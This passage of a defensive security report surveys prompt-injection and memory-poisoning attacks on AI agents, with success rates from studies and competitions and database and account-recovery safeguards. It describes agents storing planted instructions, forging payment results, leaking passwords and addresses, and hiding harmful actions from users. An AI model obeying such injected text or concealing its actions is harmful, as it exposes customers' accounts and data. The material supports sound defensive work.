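| Ordinary questions | Wrong patient (MIMIC-III) | Wrong drug (eICU) |
|---|---|---|
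| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% |

The researchers suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar across patients, so the agent may retrieve genuine records about other patients instead of the planted ones.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by varying what was already in memory and how many records the agent retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% when it held six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three. By then the memory held six genuine records and four planted ones, so a search for ten returned everything. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the rate fell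 from 53% to zero, then rose to 27%.

Their conclusion that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital with millions of records goes further than their evidence. They tested one pair of patients and used two to four attack questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15. Their agent also selected records by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, rather than by vector similarity. More importantly, a planted record competes only with records that resemble the question. The steady results for drugs suggest that a million records about other subjects wouldn't keep the agent from selecting it. In a shop with a shared memory, an attacker's best target would be a customer who rarely gets in touch.

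TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes MINJA's original success rates to the models that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used in their retest, but Dong and colleagues got those rates with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent and most detailed evidence in *MemoryDojo*. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, one of five memory systems that developers can download. They then added an attacker's text to one tool result in the agent's first task and tracked it through the rest of the run. Each run had 3 to 35 tasks from one field, such as banking or office work. The agent began every task with a fresh context, so the text could reach later tasks only through memory.

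| Memory system | Stored the text | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Agent acted on it, when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

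The share of later tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. Most of the difference between systems comes from retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returns short facts derived from stored texts, and those facts omitted the attack. Mem0 extracts facts before it stores anything, which probably explains why it lost the attacker's text so often.

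An attacker can increase the share of later tasks affected by having another model rewrite the text for each memory system over several rounds. This raised the share from 15.3% to 46.3% on Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% on Graphiti. The text also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes wrote a new memory of having done so. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories make the attacker's instruction look like an established practice.

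In a harder test, they first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from different fields. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none on Letta. This supports Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' main finding with better models and realistic search. But on Memora, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. An attacker who wants a single password reset needs to affect only one task, so the rate per run is more relevant to account takeover.

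### Attacks on products in use

Companies have already poisoned the memories of AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt from the business, intended to make the assistant remember that company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This doesn't put anyone's account at risk, but it is better evidence of real use than any laboratory test. The method would work just as well for planting a false support address.

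The security company Radware showed a more harmful version, ZombieAgent, on ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, one variant is a one-off indirect injection, in which hidden text in an email gets ChatGPT to send the user's data to an outside server. In another, the hidden text gets ChatGPT to store an instruction in its memory, so the attacker keeps his influence after that conversation ends. Radware also described a version that comes in an uploaded file and one that spreads from the victim's inbox.

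OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 and did not explain how. Despite its headline, the article describes only stolen data and lasting access, not an account takeover. Brave's attack on Comet had used a mailbox to get into an account, but the article doesn't report that Radware did the same.

Coding assistants have the same weakness. OWASP's co-lead describes MemoryTrap, a flaw he and colleagues at Cisco found in Anthropic's Claude Code. It let a routine developer task leave behind a persistent injection.

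*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) presents MemGhost, a system trained to write an injection that works at the first attempt against personal agents that keep their memory in ordinary files. The attack is meant to make the agent store a false memory and later rely on it, without the user noticing. Its main targets were OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. In the same month, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, proposed a defence that restricts what the agent may save and screens what it retrieves. They report that the defence greatly reduced the success of their own attack, GhostWriter, while the agent remained useful. An attacker who knew about the defence might succeed more often.

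A checkpoint that relies on a model's judgement can reject genuine records or let poisoned ones through. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model give each record a trust score before the agent stored it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including genuine ones, so the agent learned nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned records, all of which it had given the highest possible score.

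### A forged conversation

Attackers can also poison a chat's history while taking part in it. In *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), Guy Amit of the internet company Akamai works through an example in which an attacker tries to get a free ticket from Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that can book flights, take payments and send email.

Varda's instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker discovers this rule by asking what has to happen before a booking and by noting how Varda words its refusals. He then finds out which tools Varda has and what a genuine payment result looks like. The booking tool needs a payment reference, so he can't skip the payment step.

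Instead, he inserts an invented payment result into the conversation, in the right format and with a made-up reference. Varda checks for a payment by looking back through the conversation, finds this one, and issues the ticket. Pedro and colleagues used the same idea in 2023, when they forged a record showing that a database command had already succeeded.

Amit describes a scenario, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often current models would accept the forgery. That depends partly on how the attacker inserts it. If he types it into his own message, the chat template still labels it as the user's, so the forgery works only if its style leads the model to treat it as a tool result. If the application stores the history in the customer's browser and accepts it back without checking, he can edit the history itself. Even a model that read every label correctly would then accept the forgery,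 because the application's missing check let the software label it as a genuine tool result.

The remedy is the same for both routes. Amit recommends that the booking software look up the payment reference in the company's own records and refuse the booking if it isn't there. The shop has a similar weakness if its agent is allowed to send a reset link once the conversation includes a passing identity check result. The reset tool should get that result from the login system, because anything in the conversation may be forged.

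### A false record that contains no instruction

A payment lookup relies on the company's own records being true. If Dana's row in the shop's customer table lists an attacker's email address as verified, a password reset can give the attacker access to her account. Dana, or someone posing as her, tells the agent that she has forgotten her password. The agent reads the address from her row and passes it to the reset tool. The software checks that the address matches the one on file, then sends the attacker a working link.

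A detector of injected instructions misses this attack because the record contains no instructions, and the attacker's email address looks like any other. Dong and colleagues' experiments show how much detectors depend on suspicious wording. When they told GPT-4o exactly which kind of claim to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patients, but the same prompt flagged none of the 135 attacks on a shopping agent. A vaguer request to flag anything risky caught 123 of the attack questions about patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. At least some versions of even these attacks contained an odd claim, whereas an email field contains only an address. *MAFIA* (2026) already tests attacks that plant false facts rather than commands, against agents whose stored records are audited by a second model.

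Whether this is context poisoning depends on where the false address is stored. If it is in the agent's own notes, this is clearly context poisoning, but it isn't a prompt injection because the note gives no instruction. The shop can fix it without improving the model by having the reset tool ignore the agent's notes and take the address from the customer table.

That fix fails if the customer table itself is wrong. Calling this case context poisoning would be misleading, because the table doesn't belong to the agent. The shop's ordinary forgotten-password page also uses it, and would send the link to the same wrong address with no language model involved. The label would lead engineers to inspect the agent's memory and retrain its model, neither of which would protect Dana. A loose reading of the definition would still cover the case, because the query result enters the conversation and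 determines the next tool call. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which lists false information separately from prompt injection, also comes close, but it is about content left for an agent's tools to retrieve.

Investigators need to find out how the address got into the table. Help desk staff may have changed it for a convincing caller. Software may have linked it without checking who made the request, as the video of the Instagram thefts suggests. Or a model may have written it there after reading a planted job posting, as in Pedro and colleagues' experiment. The last case involves a prompt injection, but it happened when the address was changed, perhaps weeks before the reset and in a conversation with someone else. Investigators who read only the log of the reset will see an agent that followed its instructions correctly.

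According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint suggests that memory software should hold back a new entry that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, and give extra weight to payment details and security contacts. For an email address, the software has to compare the two values before the new one replaces the old one, because afterwards it has nothing to compare. The comparison also can't show whether a thief is making the change, so, as on Instagram, a change of address still needs proof that an attacker can't supply.

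## How often attacks succeed

The success rates in the earlier sections range from 0% to 100%, partly because some models resist attacks far better than others and partly because researchers count in different ways. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts or test cases. Counting either one differently can change the rate tenfold for the same agent.

### What a success rate counts

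Suppose the shop tests its agent on 40 tasks, such as tracing a late parcel, and tries ten hostile delivery notes on each. The agent obeys eight of the 400 notes, so 2% of attempts succeed. If those eight notes belong to eight different tasks, at least one attack succeeds in 20% of tasks, and the shop could truthfully publish either figure.

Researchers also define success differently. Ye and colleagues, for example, counted an attempted upload even if the file never arrived.

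Success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. A fixed attack uses the same ready-made text whatever the agent does, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the text in response to the defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that tried both on small models hardened with the PIPETTE training method. Fixed attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while adaptive attacks of around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks.

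Adaptation explains only part of that gap. The 10% is a share of tasks, not attempts, and covers only 40 tasks, which the researchers picked because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. But a company that saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate a persistent attacker.

A raw total of successful attacks is even less informative, because many of them may be one trick reworded. The same researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think this is partly because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on task after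 task. Forty tasks is a small sample, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

### Repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The same calculation supports Willison's remark that 99% is a failing grade in security. If a filter misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

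Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always succeeds on two of them and never on the other 98. An attacker who picks a task at random has a 2% chance of success, whether they make one attempt on that task or 50. Most agents probably fall somewhere between this case and what the formula predicts. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed within a few attempts and the remaining tasks are harder than average, so the success rate rises more and more slowly.

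Attempts can also influence each other. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's tests, a model's earlier refusals stayed in its context, and it could repeat them. But an attacker who learns from his failures makes better attempts over time, so he could in principle succeed more often than the formula predicts.

A benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, shows how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

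| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts. For 100 attempts, it predicts almost certain success, but more than a third of the attacks still failed.

The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

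A company can't use the success rate for a single attempt to work out the risk from a persistent attacker, so it should ask for the rate measured after many attempts. This matters most for a support chat, where a thief whose request fails can usually open another chat for free. An attacker who hides text in delivery notes has to place an order for every attempt and may have to wait for somebody to ask the agent about that order.

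### Passwords and other personal data

AgentDojo, the test environment that Edelman and colleagues used, contains 97 everyday tasks in four settings, including banking. Each of its 629 security test cases combines a task with an attacker's goal, such as making the agent forward a security code that arrived by email. Brave's researchers used a similar method to get into a Perplexity account through the Comet browser.

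Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, point out that AgentDojo's data-leak tests cover only data in the source that the attacker controls. They wanted to know whether injected text could also extract data the agent had seen earlier in its work.

The researchers used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. While working on a customer's request, the agent read a message that claimed to come from the customer. The message addressed the model by name and asked it to email some of the customer's details to an outside address before continuing. Of the four versions of the message, one asked for the account balance and home address, one for the password alone, and two for the password along with one or both of those details. They tried every version with every task on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama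 4.

The attack succeeded in around 20% of test cases for most models and in 40% for Llama 4. Success rates differed sharply between versions of the message. When the message didn't mention a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55%. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

The results for mixed requests are harder to interpret because the researchers counted a leak of any personal detail as a success. A model that sent the balance but withheld the password would still count as compromised, so they also counted password leaks separately. When the message asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in three of 16 cases (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two of 16 (12.5%), while the other models never did. When it asked for the password and two other details, four of the six models leaked the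 password at least once.

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models wary of revealing passwords. That caution is useful, but it does little to protect Dana's account at the shop from a thief with access to a reset tool, who can set a new password without knowing the current one. The models more freely gave away other details, such as home addresses, that some help desks accept as proof of identity.

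A 0% success rate on 16 tasks does not rule out a substantial true rate. If the true rate were 17%, 16 independent tasks would still produce no leaks about one time in 20 (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The attack was also simple. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the success rate was 12.7% when the message addressed "the model" on behalf of "the user", and 16.8% when it used the correct names for both. Choosing the best of four stock wordings for each task added only 2.5 percentage points, but an attacker could do far more by rewriting the message after each failure.

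The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. On average, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They worked more often in tasks that involved account information, login details or security alerts, and less often in payments. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an injected request is more likely to work when it resembles the task the agent is already doing. If so, support agents are at greater risk, because they spend much of their time looking up customers' details and sending messages about them.

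All six models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models resist nearly every attack in the commonly used robustness tests. The banking results are therefore better evidence of which data models protect than of how often a current model would leak it.

### Customers who lie

The shop also has to deal with people who chat directly with the agent and try to talk it into breaking its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 to do this. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes totalling $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times. Gray Swan ran the competition, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States coordinated the judging.

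In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant over several messages to look up another patient's records and reveal them. In another, participants got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that the user was 14. Some posed as the operator and issued new rules. Others claimed that a new session had begun or that the user's details had changed. A thief could similarly tell the shop's agent that Dana is now using the chat.

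The table shows average success rates for the violations that matter most here. Direct attacks came from the person in the chat, and indirect attacks were in outside material such as a log entry.

| Violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The model had to enforce the rules itself in these simulations, so the direct rates show what happens if a company relies on the model to turn dishonest customers away. They don't measure how often attacks would succeed against a reset tool with its own authorisation check.

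Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall. Developers have probably spent longer defending against users who argue with the rules than against hostile text in a log. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed a similar difference more than a year later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The competition's 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a success rate of 3.4%, but the paper's average rate for all attacks is 12.7%. Zou and colleagues calculated their rates per user session, and a session can contain several messages, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest could come from averaging over models or scenarios, which gives each one equal weight regardless of how many attempts it had.

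Every model broke its rules in every scenario at least once. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

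This set became a standard benchmark, and Anthropic used it in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5. By the spring of 2026, the attacks almost always failed against one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero even for 100. The attacks were about a year old by then, so the result shows that Anthropic had dealt with known techniques but is weaker evidence about new ones.

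### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Several AI companies helped design and sponsor the competition, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

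Each of the 41 scenarios began with a user's harmless request and a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, such as a product review or an email. In one, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply.

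Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. The size of the difference depends on the unit.

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Attacks known to work on some model, tried again | 2.5% | 45% |

Although only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants beat it at least once in more than a third of scenarios.

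Even the success rate per attempt understates the risk of an account takeover, because it leaves out attacks that the agent carried out but failed to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The most resistant models took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Once the shop has emailed a thief the link to Dana's account, he has little reason to care what the agent tells her, unless she can react before he uses the link.

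In other respects, the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, while an outsider filling in a delivery note would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the real world.

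That upper bound also needs qualification. The average includes beginners, and a few skilled participants probably had a large influence on the results. A professional thief might do much better than the average participant. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, although this made only a modest difference to Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways. The selected attacks had a 30% success rate against it with reasoning and 35% without.

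A new attack on a Claude or GPT model had only a small chance of success, but when the researchers repeated attacks that had already worked, at least half succeeded again on the same model. One template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It told the agent that it was in a simulation and gave the attacker a fake control panel.

An average success rate can therefore mislead a company in either direction. Most attackers will fail, perhaps repeatedly, until someone finds a text that works and shares it. After that, the low average understates the company's risk. This happened with the Instagram thefts once instructions spread through Telegram.

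Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools in fields such as online retail, healthcare and finance, compared with 2.5% against coding agents. A support agent belongs to the first group, so a company that buys a model for customer service shouldn't rely on the model's score in coding tests.

### The latest models

Developers now report injection tests in their system cards, and several use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. The figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The next column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column comes from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between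 AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 64.7% |
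| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | – | – | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards, although both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark and the same number of attempts. They may have used different editions or settings. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. The 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra therefore don't prove that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Comparisons within one column are safer, and show large gains for both companies over their previous models.

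The tracker is the most independent of these sources, because Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's Gemini 4 in the injection test. iAfrica reports that models whose weights anyone can download were generally easier to manipulate, so a company that hosts such a model to keep customer data in-house may be choosing one that is easier to manipulate.

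Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from competitions held up to April 2026, months before the model's release. None were written for Astra, so a determined attacker who could experiment on it might exceed the 8.5% success rate.

Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. If 0.21% of indirect attacks succeed, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. That is well below Gray Swan's 8.5%, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacking model, and then used GPT-Red evaluations to test it. This may explain part of the difference, because a model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker better than unfamiliar ones.

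Anthropic reports an even better result for Claude Opus 5 in a web browser, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were typical of real use, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation as for the 16 banking tasks. The result is still a large improvement on the 31% success rate before safeguards that an earlier VentureBeat headline gave for Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

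How Opus 5 behaves also depends on what an attacker can insert. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on it succeeded 0.2% of the time. It did far worse in Edelman and colleagues' test, where the attacker could forge a user message inside a tool result. A company can't tell from the model's score alone whether its own tools would allow this forgery.

Comparing system cards over time is also difficult. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In a separate report, it says that 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 may be worse at resisting attacks, but the attacker Anthropic used, an adaptive tool from Gray Swan, may also have been stronger. Adaptive tests are useful because their attacks improve, but this also means that results from different years aren't directly comparable.

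A low success rate does not by itself make an agent safe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If an attacker could place 200 orders with hostile notes, and each note had an independent 0.2% chance of working, he would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure might be lower if the model treats all the notes alike, or higher if he improves them as he goes.

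### Attacks outside tests

No success rate is available for real attacks. The findings of Zscaler and Microsoft, and Underhill's report on criminals' tools, show only that people are attempting them. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents read the injected text and how many followed its instructions.

Counts of victims include successes but no failures, so they can't give a success rate. Thieves breached about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Meta's internal documents. Their success rate would be 80% if they made 25,000 attempts, but 1% if they made two million. Meta might be able to work out the number of attempts from its logs, but it hasn't published one. Even a precise rate would mostly reflect a missing authorisation check, not how easily text can mislead a model.

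Published flaws are also a biased sample, because researchers who attack a product and fail seldom write about it. The Supabase, Agentforce, Now Assist and Comet cases are all attacks that succeeded. If researchers had examined 50 products and broken five, the public would probably read only about those five. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks or make a competing product. They choose well-known targets, and they can refine an attack for weeks on a system they have set up themselves.

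The bias can also hide attacks, because some companies fix flaws without reporting them and others never notice a theft. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often a typical attempt works, but they may understate how many products have a weakness.

A company can measure part of the risk itself. The shop could place test orders with harmless instructions in the delivery notes, such as a request to look up a dummy customer, and count how often its agent follows them. This would show the success rate against its own agent, tools and safeguards, at least for the wordings it tried. It could repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

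The shop would still not know how often criminals try. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, ten hostile notes a year would lead to one success every 20 years on average, while ten thousand would lead to about 50 a year.

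## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even the most resistant models sometimes fail in tests, so the shop should plan for a hostile delivery note that gets its model to write whatever tool call the attacker wants. The damage then depends on which calls the software around the model will carry out.

### The requester's rights

If an agent uses a service account that can read every customer's rows, a misled agent can read them too. The alternative is to run each tool call with the rights of the person the agent is working for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Security teams therefore have to verify whom the agent is acting for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises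 giving an agent at most its user's access rights, then reducing them as far as possible.

When a customer logs in to a shop, the shop's software stores her customer number outside the model's context. If the model calls the tool that looks up her orders, the software adds the number itself. The tool has no field for a customer number, so the model can't supply someone else's. Every sensitive call also goes through an authorisation check, which a misled model can't skip.

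Under this rule, the agent in Dana's first chat would have had to help her recover her account before telling her about the parcel. She had forgotten her password, so she may not have been logged in, and the agent found her record using an email address that anyone could have typed. A visitor who isn't logged in should be able to ask about opening hours or start an account recovery, but not see Dana's orders.

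Running the agent with the requester's rights doesn't help much if those rights are broad, as they were for the ServiceNow administrator in Costello's test. It also doesn't stop a hidden instruction from changing Dana's email address during her own chat, because she is allowed to change it. For changes to login details, the software should ask for fresh proof of identity, such as her password or a code from her phone, on a page that the agent can't fill in.

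### Rules for recovering an account

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, set out what that proof should be when a customer can't log in. NIST wrote them for federal services, so they don't bind the shop, but they cover its problem in detail. They recognise four methods of recovery:

- **Saved recovery code.** The service gives the customer a long random code when she opens the account, and she keeps it offline, for example on paper. It works once.
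- **Issued recovery code.** The service sends a code of at least six digits to a recovery address on the account. The code expires after at most 24 hours if sent by email and 10 minutes if sent by text message or phone call. By post, the limit is 21 days within the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere.
- **Recovery contact.** The code goes to a trusted person whom the customer named in advance.
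- **Repeated identity proofing.** The customer proves her identity again, which is possible only if the service verified it before.

A customer whose account has only a password needs one code, obtained by any of the first three methods. If the account has two-factor authentication, she needs either two codes obtained by different methods or one code and a factor she still has. If the service has verified her identity before, it can repeat that process instead. Stricter rules apply to some accounts with the highest level of protection.

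Dana's account has only a password, so an emailed link that expires within a day is enough. The shop's software should send it to the email address on her account, and should generate the link and check it on a page outside the chat. The model then doesn't have to give the reset tool an address. The link also never enters the agent's context, where a hidden instruction could get the agent to repeat it.

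NIST lets the person asking for recovery choose where the code goes, which is safe only if they must choose from addresses the owner has already set up. A new address counts only after someone has entered a confirmation code sent to it, but the Instagram thieves could have passed that test with their own address. The guidelines prevent this by letting only the "subscriber", meaning the established owner, add an address. Someone who has yet to prove their identity is a "claimant" and may not add one. The shop should accept a new address only from a customer who is logged in.

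A customer who has lost access to both her email and her password needs a saved code, a second recovery address or a recovery contact, so the shop has to offer these beforehand. The guidelines let a service add another method, such as dealing with one of its agents (presumably a human one), if it documents a risk analysis. But they still require a recovery code for any account whose owner the service has never identified, so a visitor can't use a persuasive story in place of the code.

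The service also notifies the owner of every recovery and tells her what to do if she didn't request it. It must support at least two notification addresses. If the only one on the account is the address that received the code, the service must also send a letter. The shop can do this because it delivers parcels to Dana's home. The letter may arrive days after a theft, but a thief who controls her email account can't delete it.

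These rules don't fully protect against a false record, because the address on file is then the attacker's. A second factor would stop him, and a notice to another address might alert Dana.

The shop could also leave resets out of the agent's tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as referring a customer to the settings panel to change her password. For a customer who can't log in, the chatbot could link to the forgotten-password page instead. A misled model could at worst show the wrong link from the list. The shop would lose some convenience but keep its existing recovery process.

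### Database permissions

The simplest database safeguard is a read-only role:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO support_agent;
```

If the agent's database role can only read data, the database rejects any command to delete a table or change someone's address, as it did in Pedro and colleagues' tests. But it still runs a stranger's query for all names and email addresses, because that query only reads data.

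The data can then leave through the agent's reply or another tool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent could only query a database and another could only send messages. A user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database led the system to email the summary to an outsider as well. The leak didn't require the system to change any rows, so a read-only database role would not have prevented it.

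Row-level security restricts reading as well. In PostgreSQL, once the shop has switched it on for a table, a rule could look like this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The shop's software takes Dana's customer number from her login and stores it in the setting `app.customer_id` before running the model's query. The database then applies the condition to every query on the table, however the model worded it. With a similar rule on the customers table, the stranger's query would return only his own details, or nothing if he wasn't logged in.

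Two details can defeat this. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from the rules, so the agent needs to connect as a different user. SQL can also change the setting that holds the customer number for its connection, so if the model writes its own SQL, an attacker could get it to change that number before querying the data. The shop would have to block such commands, including those inside a query that otherwise only reads, or give each customer a separate database identity.

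A restricted view is a stored query that shows only chosen columns. The agent's role can read the view but not the table behind it. If the view of orders omits the delivery note, an instruction hidden in the note can't reach the model through the view, but the agent also can't tell Dana that she asked the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour. In PostgreSQL, a view normally reads the table with the view owner's rights, which can bypass the row rules unless the developer sets the view to use the caller's rights.

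A fixed query restricts the agent most:

```sql
SELECT order_number, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND order_number = $2;
```

The software fills in `$1` from the login, and the model supplies only `$2`. If an attacker gives the agent someone else's order number, no row matches both values. This would have stopped the shop chatbot that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe from giving customers' addresses to anyone with an order number. This is probably the best of the four options for a support agent, because customers tend to ask the same few questions. It suits a data analyst less well, because an analyst's questions are hard to predict.

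### Redesigning an SQL agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. One of their ten case studies is an SQL agent that answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook.

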